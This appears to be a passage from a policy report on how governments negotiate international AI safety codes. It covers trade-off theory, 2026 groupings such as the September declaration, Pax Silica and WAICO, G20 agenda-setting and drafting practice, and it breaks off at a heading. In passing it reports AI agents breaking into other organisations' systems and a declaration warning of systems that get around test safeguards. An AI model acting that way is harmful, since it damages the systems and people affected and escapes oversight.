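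*Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), by the same three scholars, notes that many international organisations start small and expand, and argues that the founders can have a rational motive for this. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, explains their reasoning with an example of eleven states that pollute a shared body of water. Some states are more willing to cut pollution than others, and members vote by simple majority on one limit for all, so the member in the middle gets the limit it prefers. If all eleven join, the middle member is the sixth most willing state. If only the five most willing join, it is the third, and the limit is much stricter. The founders can admit the other states later, once those states will accept that limit.

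The problem is harder in a group that works by consensus, such as the G20, because the least willing member sets the limit.

Gilligan objected that the trade-off depends on the assumption that all members must adopt the same policy. Many agreements don't require this. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change, for example, set different emissions levels for each country with a target. In Gilligan's own model, one state proposes which countries to invite and a separate level of cooperation for each. If any of them refuses, the proposal fails and bargaining starts again, possibly with a different proposer. The proposer can ask less of a reluctant state without loosening anyone else's obligations, so excluding that state gains nothing and loses its contribution. Gilligan thought this helped explain why the founders of the GATT, the 1947 trade agreement, invited countries so widely. Its early members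 included some of the most protectionist countries, such as India.

An AI code could let countries take on different commitments in some areas, such as the deadline for opening a testing institute or the amount they pay into a shared fund. This is harder where a rule works only if it is the same for everyone, such as the definition of an incident that countries must report to one another. Rivalry also makes it harder, because an American developer that has to run expensive tests will object if its Chinese competitors have a lighter duty, and vice versa. A declaration leaves little room for different commitments because everyone signs the same text, so the trade-off is likely to be sharper for a declaration than for a pledge-and-review arrangement.

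### A worked example

A calculation with invented numbers shows when excluding a reluctant state makes the agreement better. Suppose the most reluctant state will accept a code no stricter than 2 out of 10, and the next most reluctant will accept one no stricter than 4. Every state that joins must agree to the code. The value of the code is its strictness multiplied by the share of the world's AI computing power that it covers.

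| Who joins | Strictness | Computing power covered | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, under one rule | 2 | 100% | 2.0 |
| Everyone except a reluctant state with 75% | 4 | 25% | 1.0 |
| Everyone except a reluctant state with 15% | 4 | 85% | 3.4 |
| Everyone, but the reluctant state with 75% has its own level | 2 for that state, 4 for the rest | 100% | 2.5 |
| Everyone, but the reluctant state with 15% has its own level | 2 for that state, 4 for the rest | 100% | 3.7 |

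With these numbers, excluding the reluctant state gives a better result only if that state holds less than half of the computing power. The last two rows apply Gilligan's point. If the reluctant state can join at its own level, including it is always better than leaving it out.

Tanner and colleagues cite the UN panel's estimates of a 75 per cent share for the United States and 15 per cent for China. These cover only the 500 largest AI supercomputers, so the shares of all computing power may differ. The strictness scores do not describe either country, and which of the two is more reluctant depends on the subject. In September 2026 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). China might object more strongly to inspections.

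If only the United States is left out, the remaining countries have to agree on a strictness above 8 to do better than the weak code that includes everyone, whereas if only China is left out, anything above about 2.4 is enough. If both are left out, the code covers about 10 per cent of the computing power, and even the maximum strictness of 10 gives a value of only 1.0.

Among other simplifications, the model assumes that an excluded state never joins, whereas Downs and colleagues expected outsiders to join later. If the state with 75 per cent later accepted the founders' strictness of 4, the value would rise to 4.0, higher than any result in the table. But the founders would need some way to get it to join, and a country with most of the world's computing power has little need to hurry.

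Members can also put pressure on outsiders by refusing to let companies sell untested models in their markets. Foreign developers that want those customers then have to run the tests, so the code affects more computing power than its members own. This matters most for places such as the European Union, which has many customers but few of the leading developers.

Free-riding can reduce the advantage of excluding a country. An outsider benefits when other countries make their models safer, while its own companies avoid the cost. Members may then accept only a less strict code, to avoid handicapping their own companies. In the example with China outside, the advantage of exclusion disappears if the strictness members will accept drops from 4 to below about 2.4.

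Computing power is also an imperfect measure of danger. A single badly secured model can do harm out of proportion to its developer's share of the world's chips, and a government outside the code may have strict laws. The calculation is most useful when the shares being compared are far apart, such as 75 and 15 per cent.

### A few decisive states

A small group can still cover most of a problem when few countries are responsible for it. The Montreal Protocol on ozone came into force in 1989 with 29 states and the European Community. Gilligan notes that these members accounted for 82 per cent of the world's consumption of CFCs, the main chemicals involved.

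Frontier AI is even more concentrated. *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* (Werbach, 2025) argues that the hard problems of AI oversight need the direct involvement of both the United States and China. Werbach points out that Washington and Moscow cooperated during the Cold War to prevent accidental nuclear escalation and the spread of nuclear weapons, because both would have suffered from a mistake. He thinks frontier safety offers a similar shared interest, but a limited one, because many dangerous uses of AI, such as finding unknown security flaws to attack, are also useful to armies and spies, and neither government is likely to give them up.

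In the worked example, a code between only the United States and China could be worth slightly less than one that includes everyone. The two countries together would cover about 90 per cent of the computing power, but if one of them accepts only 2, the value is 1.8. Leaving out the other 191 UN members would improve the code only if they were the ones holding it back. The better argument for a two-country group is that two governments can speak more frankly and share secrets they would not share with a hundred.

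Governments can also narrow the subject and keep the membership wide. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article from a security policy centre in Geneva, identifies four dangers that worry governments with otherwise different policies: cyberattacks on critical systems, help with biological or chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and systems their operators cannot control. It recommends starting with those, as states did with aviation and nuclear safety. A country that accepts a strictness of 2 for AI in general might accept much more for biological weapons alone. But countries that agree on a danger may still disagree about who may inspect a laboratory, and the article's evidence comes largely from national laws and guidance rather than from anything these countries have negotiated together.

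### Clubs that reward their members

In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus proposed a way to stop free-riding without permanently excluding reluctant states. A group of countries would adopt a common minimum carbon price and charge a tariff on all imports from countries outside the group. An outsider would then choose between paying for its own emissions cuts and paying the tariff. In his modelling, coalitions without penalties held together only if they made minimal cuts, but with small trade penalties, a large coalition could make deep cuts and remain stable.

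A club like this needs a benefit that it can withhold from outsiders, which Gilligan calls an excludable benefit. Low tariffs are an example, because a country can offer them to some trading partners and not others. Most benefits of AI safety are more like those of cutting pollution, which can't be limited to chosen countries. If a developer stops its model from helping someone make a pathogen, people everywhere are safer, whether or not their governments have signed anything. Chips and access to the best models are excludable, so they could serve as the reward for joining.

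Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition to shape international AI rules when they spoke to G7 leaders at Évian in June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, which relied on anonymous sources quoted by CNBC. Amodei suggested that members cooperate on access to frontier models and on trade in chips and components that excluded China. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly agreed that the United States could lead such a coalition. The leaders made no binding commitments.

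Nordhaus wanted outsiders to join his club, and any country could escape the tariff by adopting the carbon price. In the reported version of Amodei's idea, however, China is outside the chip trade from the start, so it has little reason to adopt the members' safety rules in the hope of getting in. It might still adopt some for other reasons.

Members also have to trust that they will receive the reward. On 12 June, five days before the lunch at Évian, the US government imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, and the company disabled both worldwide to comply. In a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised in August, participants said that many countries in Pax Silica, the American-led technology partnership, wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American frontier models. Members have less reason to accept burdensome rules in exchange for access if another member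 can cut them off at short notice.

### What excluded states do

The main argument against small groups is that excluded states have no reason to follow the rules and may not accept that anyone had the right to make them. The point about compliance is strongest for China and the United States. A state that has not signed a voluntary code has not even made a political promise that others can hold it to. Rishi Sunak invited China to Bletchley for this reason too.

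Legitimacy matters for countries with little computing power too, since their citizens will use systems that others have tested and approved. At the launch of China's World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2026, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said that a few countries or companies could not govern AI and that "every nation needs a seat at the table" (Xinhua, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026). Pakistan's representative told the Security Council in September that measures taken in the name of safety "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg read this as a reference to American controls on advanced chips. A government that suspects that safety rules are meant to protect another country's lead will probably resist them, even if they are sensible.

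Dozens of governments adopted the G7's Hiroshima code even though they had no part in writing it. Most of them gave up little, and none was a leading AI power that the drafters had deliberately kept out. The Hiroshima case suggests that a small group can write a text that friendly countries later accept, but it offers little guidance on whether a rival would accept one.

### Four groupings of 2026

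The **US-China dialogue**, the smallest of the new groupings, began in New York in September, when the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met China's vice-premier, He Lifeng. According to Roytburg, the United States proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. Both governments then announced a regular dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are almost identical except that the Americans call the technology "super intelligence". Both announcements give a time for the next exchange of views but no date for opening the channel. Before President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said the talks would also cover good practice in testing advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury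 Secretary*.

The leaders met on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to always keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that this did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. The Chinese version is more general. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency, which said Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Werbach mentions a narrower agreement from late 2024, in which Xi and President Biden committed to letting only a human launch a nuclear strike. If Bessent's account is accurate, Trump and Xi have extended that principle to other military decisions, but only verbally. The two leading AI powers have so far agreed on very little that others could check.

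The countries behind the **September declaration** asked for much more. President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway initiated it, and 20 countries and the EU had signed by 22 September. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* lists the signatories, including Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. They say companies should have to test frontier models before release and should give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They also asked UN members to explore creating an international institution that would set standards, make verification possible and call governments together when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds.

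Neither the United States nor China signed. As the trade-off predicts, leaders who did not need either country's consent could ask for mandatory tests and verification. But the signatories can have at most about a tenth of the computing power in the UN panel's estimate, and they have not created the institution they called for. Guterres welcomed the declaration, which remains open to other leaders. Its effect will depend largely on whether the signatories require tests in their own markets and whether they can persuade the United States or China to join.

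Pax Silica includes the United States and excludes China. It aims to secure supplies of chips, minerals and other parts of the AI supply chain, so it deals with model safety only marginally. It had 24 signatories by the end of June 2026. On 15 November, ten of its participants signed the San Francisco Declaration: the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. They agreed to protect sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure together, according to Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), which reprints the declaration and the US State Department's announcement. The State Department proposed five working groups, including one on AI security and resilience.

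Fewer countries signed as the American texts became more specific. June's general statement in favour of growth had 35 signatories, while the November declaration had ten. That looks like a trade-off between the number of signatories and how specific the text is, but the ten signed at a "founders retreat", and the other participants may not have been asked. Pax Silica also has more to offer its members than the September group does. In July the State Department invited bids for awards of $1 million to $50 million each for a system to speed up shipments of chips and minerals, starting with a trial in Panama. Some participants quoted by Tanner and colleagues still doubted what the initiative had to offer without a public plan.

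China objected to the November declaration the next day. Its foreign ministry's spokeswoman said that countries should not form "exclusive groupings" on AI, according to *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (Tseng, 2026), an article in The Epoch Times, a newspaper strongly opposed to the Chinese Communist Party.

China's own group is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). It had 29 founding members, including Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan and Russia, and 38 members by November, according to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro* (2026). The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* notes that no G7 or EU country was among the founders. WAICO aims to make AI beneficial, safe and fair, and especially to help poorer countries obtain and use it. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO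 to establish specialized department on AI ethics* reports that countries can join whatever their political system or values. China's ambassador in Washington has invited the United States to join, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*.

WAICO has put broad membership first, and its results so far are mostly institutional. China was the first country to ratify the founding agreement, and members have held a first summit in Beijing, where Iran proposed a department for AI ethics. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026) gives 26 November as both the date the agreement takes effect and the date of Russia's decree accepting it, so its author may have confused the two. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised called WAICO more of an exercise in appearances than a source of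 clear commitments. They spoke in July, within days of its founding, and in a forum where no one had to defend China's position, so their verdict needs testing against WAICO's work in its first years.

These groups overlap even though their sponsors are rivals. Kazakhstan belongs to both WAICO and Pax Silica, and signed the September declaration. Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed both the September declaration and the one in San Francisco. Countries other than the two leading powers can benefit from several groups as long as none requires them to choose. A club that made its benefits conditional on strict safety rules would force that choice and might lose some of these members.

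Britain signed in San Francisco, so it will start work on the Manchester Compact as a partner in the American-led group. It was not among the first signatories in September and has not publicly joined the call for mandatory testing.

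## What governments want and how the host sets the agenda

When Britain starts the G20 talks, the other governments will mostly accept that advanced AI carries risks. They disagree about which risks a joint text should cover, what they should get for signing it, and who should check compliance. A host can do little to change those positions, but it has considerable control over which subjects the governments discuss and in what order.

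### What each government wants

The United States wants other countries to adopt AI quickly and keep their markets open to foreign suppliers. It hosted the G20's technology ministers in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, in September 2026, and their statement reflects those aims. The ministers affirmed that consumers would choose between AI models "through free market competition". They also said they would seek to address unnecessary rules that make companies store data inside a country. Both points favor the United States, where most of the leading developers are based.

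American officials treat the risks mainly as a matter of national security. Tanner and colleagues describe an executive order from June 2026 that sets up a voluntary scheme for developers to give the federal government up to 30 days' access to their most capable models before release. The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing. It does not mention testing, but a separate government centre has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. The United States therefore already does some of what a safety code would include, as long as the arrangement stays voluntary and under American control. Before the Chapel Hill meeting, a White House official said the United States would ask the G20 not to build new institutions for governing AI, according to The Next Web's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (2026).

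In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China called for AI to remain under human control and for testing based on levels of risk. It also opposed "exclusive groups" and the use of technological monopolies to hold other countries back, which is a complaint about American chip controls. China has since begun to build the kind of cooperation it prefers. Tanner and colleagues report that a Chinese state research academy launched an initiative at a UN technology summit in Geneva in July 2026 for organisations around the world to pool their methods for evaluating models. China accepts testing but wants a share in designing the tests, and it wants safety rules kept separate from restrictions on what it can buy.

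The European Union already has binding rules, so it mainly wants other governments to move closer to them. In Geneva its representative, Roberto Viola, called for a credible and independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. At Chapel Hill a European Commission vice-president, Henna Virkkunen, raised the weaknesses that rogue AI models had exposed and said "it's not easy to agree among so many different countries", according to TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026). The EU cannot easily accept a text that treats its AI Act as a mistake. But it has postponed the act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months, which makes it harder for the EU to press others to regulate sooner.

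India's position combines parts of several other countries' positions. Its AI governance guidelines of November 2025 list loss of control among the risks, along with deepfakes and discrimination. But they rely on existing laws and include "innovation over restraint" among their principles, which is close to American policy. India also wants wider access to computing power, and made this the subject of a working group when it hosted the AI summit in February 2026. It would probably resist a code that reserved the most capable models for countries that already have them.

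Smaller developing countries worry about depending on systems they cannot test or switch off. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said in November 2026 that an AI company should pay if its agent hacks a Barbadian bank, and that her government needs an emergency switch and should make it a condition of purchase, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*. These governments want money, training and computing power in exchange for supporting international rules. TechCentral.ie's *UN chief Guterres calls for global framework to manage risks* reports that Mottley called for investment in local infrastructure, data and skills so that countries could protect their sovereignty.

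The middle powers have made the most specific demands on safety. Their September declaration, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), warns of AI systems that get around test safeguards, exploit security flaws and break into real systems. They want models tested before release and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also promise to strengthen oversight "without widening the gap" in access to AI, a phrase that may have helped to bring in Kenya and South Africa. Thirty-two states had signed by late November.

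The call asks companies to develop safety protocols that include "mandatory" testing, but only governments can make a test mandatory for all companies, and the signatories did not promise to pass such laws. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the call also does not specify which technical thresholds would trigger action.

France, which like Britain was not among the first signatories, issued its own Paris Call for AI Security. President Emmanuel Macron said in November that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed it, and that accepting its principles should be a condition of access to markets, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. Losing that access would be a penalty much like the tariff in Nordhaus's climate club. The condition would also cross the limit the United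 States set at Chapel Hill, since the companies that would lose access are mostly American.

### What governments told the UN

The UN spent six months asking governments, companies, researchers and campaigners what its Global Dialogue on AI Governance should cover. It had received more than 1,500 written submissions by the time the dialogue opened in Geneva in July 2026. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning help for countries to acquire the skills, institutions and computing power to develop and oversee AI themselves. Most other groups put safety first, according to a UN announcement carried by IT-Online.

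Governments may still care a lot about safety. The UN's question, which the OECD (2026) reproduced in its submission, let respondents choose up to four of seven themes, including "safe, secure and trustworthy AI". If the ranking comes from that question, a government that chose capacity-building could also have chosen safety, and safety may have come a close second. The UN also asked about priorities for "active engagement by your entity", and the OECD explained its choices by what it could contribute. A ministry in a country without AI developers might choose capacity-building because it has work to do in that area, even if it also fears dangerous models.

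The ranking still matters for a safety code because only governments can adopt one in the G20 or the UN, and the researchers and campaigners who put safety first have no vote. Suppose a code consists only of testing and reporting duties for the companies that build frontier models. Most countries have no such companies, so the code would place almost no burden on them, but it would also do nothing about the problem their governments put first. Those governments would have little reason to work for its adoption, and some may withhold support until they get something in return.

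Some measures serve both aims. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for technology, cited World Bank figures showing that rich countries have 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents while the poorest have six, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). A country without such a team cannot report an AI incident reliably, whatever agreements it has signed. Vukosi Marivate, a member of the UN's scientific panel on AI, said that models perform markedly worse in African languages and Caribbean creoles. Tests in those languages would help local users and might also reveal weaknesses that a developer testing in English missed.

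Finlay and Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, who led the Geneva discussions on safety, proposed a bargain of this kind in *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026). They called for independent testing of new systems before release and suggested that the UN draw up a common safety baseline from existing texts, including the G7's Hiroshima code and the commitments companies made in Seoul. They also wanted a trust fund, like the one that supports the UN's climate science panel, to pay for poorer countries to take part. The baseline would save governments from negotiating every principle again, but someone would have to decide which parts of the older texts to keep.

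Finlay and Bogantes Zamora counted 170 countries in Geneva. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, later said that 111 of the countries there had never taken part in a debate on AI. A host therefore cannot assume that these countries regard the earlier safety texts as a settled starting point.

### What a chair can control

In *The Power of the Chair* (2010), the political scientist Jonas Tallberg explained why states give a chair special powers. Talks among many parties tend to break down when delegations raise so many issues that the talks never start, hide how far they would compromise and so miss possible deals, or have nobody who can speak for the group to outsiders. A chair can put the issues in order, hear each side's real position in confidence, and represent the group in public.

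These powers also let the chair favour its own interests. In an earlier study of the EU Council of Ministers' rotating presidency, Tallberg distinguished between adding an issue to the agenda, giving it more or less weight, and keeping it off. Outsiders find exclusion hardest to notice because it leaves nothing in the final text to object to.

The host's simplest tool for setting the agenda is the title. When Britain called its 2023 meeting the AI Safety Summit, a minister who wanted to talk about jobs or chip exports had to explain why. The American hosts called the Chapel Hill statement an "innovation" statement, so anyone who wanted to talk about safety had to justify raising it.

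A **concept note** is a short paper in which the chair proposes themes and a structure before negotiations begin. The co-chairs of the UN dialogue, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, had to work with seven themes already listed by the General Assembly. Their draft note grouped these themes into clusters, according to IISD's *UN Calls for Inputs to Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. AI's opportunities came first and the gap between countries second. Safety was third in the final programme, although it was the first option on the UN's form. The co-chairs drafted their note while the UN was still collecting submissions, so the submissions cannot explain the order, though the co-chairs may well have known from earlier talks that governments preferred capacity-building.

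Governments settle a great deal in preparatory meetings before ministers arrive. Only delegations with enough staff can attend all of these meetings, where the chair learns what each government will accept. The Next Web reported that the Chapel Hill meeting was the first in a series leading to the G20 leaders' summit in December. For those three months, anyone who wanted changes would have to argue against the text ministers agreed in September.

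The chair also sets the order of sessions and chooses outside speakers. The Americans had Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia attend in person and Elon Musk join by video, an unusual group for a meeting of governments. Huang told delegates to regulate "practical and actual harm", not theoretical harm. Most of the serious harms that frontier AI might cause have not happened yet, so his rule would exclude them.

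The chair's most powerful tool is the first draft, because a delegation that dislikes a sentence in it has to ask for a change. The chair has even more freedom when writing a summary. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* presents the UN co-chairs' summary as listing four areas of "emerging convergence", starting with AI's promise for development and the divides between countries. Other chairs could have put safety first after hearing the same speeches.

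G20 presidencies have regularly used these powers. Turobov (2025), in *The G20’s Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race*, analysed 71 official documents from 2016 to 2024 and found that hosts tied AI to their own interests. Germany emphasised financial services, Argentina education, Italy labour rights and Indonesia tourism. Brazil raised algorithmic bias in hiring and promotion. Turobov saw this as steady cooperation in which each host built on the last, and he found no language of competition or rivalry in the passages on AI. The record also supports the less flattering explanation that members let each host have its theme because the texts required little of them.

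Tallberg also described the limits of these powers. The other members can watch what the chair does and, in some bodies, replace it. If a text needs everyone's consent, the chair can influence which acceptable text the group chooses, but it cannot get them to adopt one that a member finds worse than no agreement. Where the chair rotates, the government holding it also knows that another will soon have the same powers.

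The G20's AI agenda changed within a year as the presidency passed from South Africa to the United States. South Africa's summit in November 2025 linked AI to development and digital equity. According to the Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance*, the United States stayed away and declined to join the declaration, but the others adopted it anyway. The article called this a diplomatic triumph for the Global South and argued that norms are hard to shift once countries have set them. Ten months later, under the US presidency, the G20's technology ministers agreed to a statement about innovation, adoption and investment.

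### From safety to impact

The dedicated AI summits changed in a similar way as each host set its own programme.

| Summit | Title | Main subjects | Place of frontier risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | Misuse of frontier models and loss of control over them | Most of the programme |
| Seoul, May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | Safety, innovation and inclusion | One of three aims, with separate safety commitments by companies |
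| Paris, February 2025 | AI Action Summit | Public-interest AI, work, innovation and culture, trust, global governance | Part of the theme of trust |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | AI Impact Summit | Seven working groups, on subjects including skills, inclusion, science and access to computing power | Part of one working group, on safe and trusted AI |

The Seoul summit added subjects to the agenda but removed little. Its leaders declared support for "safe, innovative and inclusive" AI, and ministers still discussed severe risks from frontier models. The Paris summit changed the agenda more. The French government wanted to attract investment as well as discuss public policy, and Macron used the occasion to promote €109 billion of planned private spending on AI in France. The final statement listed safety among the qualities AI should have, but dropped Bletchley's warning of catastrophic harm.

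Bletchley had also covered AI's benefits, though. The declaration published by the UK government opens with AI's "enormous global opportunities" and welcomes work on inclusive growth and sustainable development before mentioning any risk. Later hosts could present their programmes as building on themes Britain had already accepted. They changed how much time each theme received, which is what Tallberg meant by giving an issue more or less weight.

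### The Carolina Principles

At Chapel Hill the ministers also approved *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (G20, 2026), a list of 24 aims. Most concern funding research, testing new technology and helping companies bring products to market. Under the principles, governments should apply existing sector rules "where appropriate" and limit new regulation to novel problems that existing law cannot adequately address. They should also weigh what their citizens lose when adoption is delayed.

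The published text favours existing regulators but does not advise against creating new regulatory bodies for AI, although press reports such as The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026) said that it did. A government that believes frontier AI poses a new kind of problem could set up a new body and still follow the principles.

Before the meeting, the United States had said it would ask the ministers to rule out new institutions. They agreed instead to "preserve national sovereignty" while "allowing for engagement in international discussions". Without the earlier drafts, we cannot know who asked for which words, but the result fits Tallberg's account. As host, the United States got its subject and most of its emphasis, though not the explicit prohibition its officials had described. It also got to announce the result, and news reports repeated its interpretation.

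It is also uncertain whether every member endorsed the principles, although the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said they all did. The text is written only on behalf of "Ministers of the G20 who assembled in Chapel Hill", which would be accurate even if a member was missing. The doubt is about South Africa, because President Trump announced in November 2025 that he would not invite it to the 2026 leaders' summit.

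The hosts kept safety almost entirely off the agenda. The word does not appear in the Carolina Principles, and it appears only once in the longer ministers' statement, in a passage on comparing technical data. Brazil's G20 texts of 2024 had promised to use "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, but the ministers at Chapel Hill dropped "safe" and wrote repeatedly of "secure and trustworthy" AI. They also named national competitiveness as a goal, the kind of language Turobov had not found in earlier G20 texts on AI.

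Governments committed to very little by agreeing to these texts. Nineteen days later, leaders or foreign ministers of Australia, Canada, Germany and Türkiye, all G20 members, joined the Finnish and Norwegian call. Canada had already signalled that it would argue at Chapel Hill for a balance between innovation and public safety. These governments could sign both because the principles are flexible and do not rule out cooperation on frontier risks. TechRepublic thought China's support was also tactical, since light rules from outside suit both leading AI powers.

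Britain could use the same flexibility to present loss of control over an AI system as one of the novel problems for which the principles allow new rules. The ministers also acknowledged the G20's AI Principles of 2019, which do include safety. A British draft that cites both texts would be harder for the United States to dismiss as a change of direction, though an American delegation could still refuse it.

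### The Bridgetown summit

Barbados and the UN secretary-general held the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety on 23 November 2026. Their safety agenda differed from Britain's in 2023. They left out military uses of AI and devoted one roundtable to access, inclusion and linguistic diversity. Ministers from Norway and Finland were due to attend, along with the heads of AI safety institutes. The United States planned to send a senior diplomat, and the UN also expected Chinese experts to attend.

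Guterres wanted governments to develop a shared framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. Gill described it as something countries could use to build their own safety systems, "not a treaty" and "not regulation". In his opening remarks, reported in WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026), Guterres said he did not assume that one model would suit every country. He wanted comparable assessments, common terms and more capacity to test AI in local conditions.

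The organisers planned no negotiated outcome, so no government could block the final text. The hosts issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity in their own name. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that the call urges governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also proposed regional pools of graphics processors, the chips used to train and run AI models, to give every country a basic level of computing power. Guterres asked member states to start discussing the risk framework and finish it within a year.

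This freedom left the hosts with weaker backing. Berliner Zeitung found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing, and it was unclear which governments would formally support the appeal. Guterres has proposed a global fund for AI capacity, with a target of about $3 billion in initial pledges, but the Call to Action names no donors. The Bridgetown hosts asked for much more than the Chapel Hill host, who got broad consent for an undemanding text, but no government in Bridgetown had to say whether it agreed.

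Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue the framework. His one-year deadline falls in November 2027, the same month as the Manchester summit. The UN dialogue meets in New York in May 2027 for the last session under its present mandate. Britain could use that meeting to find out what developing countries want before it circulates a final text, though it might find that they prefer the UN framework to a British one.

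### Lost focus or the price of participation

Campaigners see the change in summit themes as a retreat. The petition *AI Summits Need to Take Safety Seriously Again* calls the move from "safety" to "action" to "impact" a grim trend, and quotes MIT professor Max Tegmark, who said of Paris that "it almost felt like they were trying to undo Bletchley". Campaigners argue that a few dangers could affect everyone, that only a few companies could cause them, and that governments have limited time to act. A summit that gives those dangers one session among many is likely to produce little on them. Other forums already discuss jobs, education and development, but the summits were the only regular meeting of leaders about the risks of frontier AI.

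Defenders of the broader programme reply that countries with no part in Bletchley will not keep supporting rules on frontier AI if nobody discusses their priorities. They argue that hosts have to spend time on skills and computing power to get wide support for safety later.

That support has begun to appear, but the wider summits may not have caused it. South Africa and Kazakhstan, neither of which signed at Bletchley, were among the first to call for mandatory testing in September 2026, and a small island state then hosted a summit on safety. Both events followed a summer in which AI agents from leading companies broke into other organisations' systems, and those incidents probably did more to change governments' minds than the programmes in Paris and New Delhi. That autumn, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI in their General Assembly speeches, up from three in 2017. India, Brazil and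 Indonesia, the largest developing democracies in the G20, were not among the first signatories of the call for mandatory testing.

Neither account explains Chapel Hill, where the host removed safety from the agenda for reasons of its own. In exchange, developing countries got voluntary partnerships for training workers, under an American plan called the AI Prosperity Compact, rather than a fund or a pool of chips. A host can therefore drop safety without advancing inclusion, and the Bridgetown programme suggests that a host can also discuss both.

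Britain would need money to make that combination credible in Manchester. At Bletchley, it and its partners announced £80 million for Africa, roughly a thirtieth of what Guterres now wants for his fund.

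## How the text is drafted, from first note to final version

The host has the most freedom at the start of a negotiation, when its officials alone can choose the subjects and wording. Other delegations then work through the draft for months, and leaders can change only a few phrases when they meet without reopening the rest. The order varies between forums, but most summit texts go through a scoping note, private soundings, a zero draft, written comments, bargaining over bracketed words, sherpa meetings and a final session of ministers or leaders.

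### Who can change the words at each step

The host begins with a scoping note, or concept note. Other governments can comment on it but can rarely replace it. If the host proposes principles for companies, a delegation that prefers promises by governments has to argue for a different kind of document before drafting begins.

The host's officials then ask other governments, one at a time, what they want, what they could accept and what they would refuse. A government that makes its case at this stage can get a phrase into the first draft without having to defend it in front of the others.

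The host also writes the zero draft, and usually copies as much wording as it can from earlier texts. Diplomats call this wording agreed language. A government can still object to a sentence it accepted a year ago, but it has to explain what has changed. Britain can draw on the G20 documents on AI that Turobov analysed.

Next, delegations send in written changes by a deadline. This is the first time all of them can alter the text. Most changes add words, so drafts tend to grow. A small government with nobody to spare for a long document may not comment at all.

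The chair combines the competing versions in one draft with brackets. Take an invented example, in which the zero draft reads: "Developers should submit frontier models to independent testing before release." After comments it might look like this:

> Developers [should] [are encouraged to] submit [frontier] [advanced] models to [independent] testing before release [, as appropriate].

Four disputes with two outcomes each give 16 possible sentences. The chair will look for one that every delegation can accept rather than go through them all, such as "Developers are encouraged to submit advanced models to testing, including independent testing as appropriate, before release." Every delegation can find some of its own words there. A developer that released a model no outsider had tested would go against the zero draft but not against this compromise.

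Specialists settle most brackets in working groups and pass the rest to the sherpas. Unlike the specialists, sherpas can trade across subjects, for example by offering a concession on debt relief in return for stronger wording on AI testing. A few disputes may take up most of the time. The declaration from the 2023 G20 summit in New Delhi had 83 paragraphs, and India's sherpa, Amitabh Kant, wrote afterwards that the passages on the war in Ukraine had taken over 200 hours of negotiation, 300 bilateral meetings and 15 drafts.

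Ministers or leaders deal with whatever disagreements remain. They have the authority to give up positions their officials were instructed to defend, but they have little time and often know little about the details, so sherpas try to leave them a choice between two or three phrases.

### How the G7 wrote the Hiroshima code

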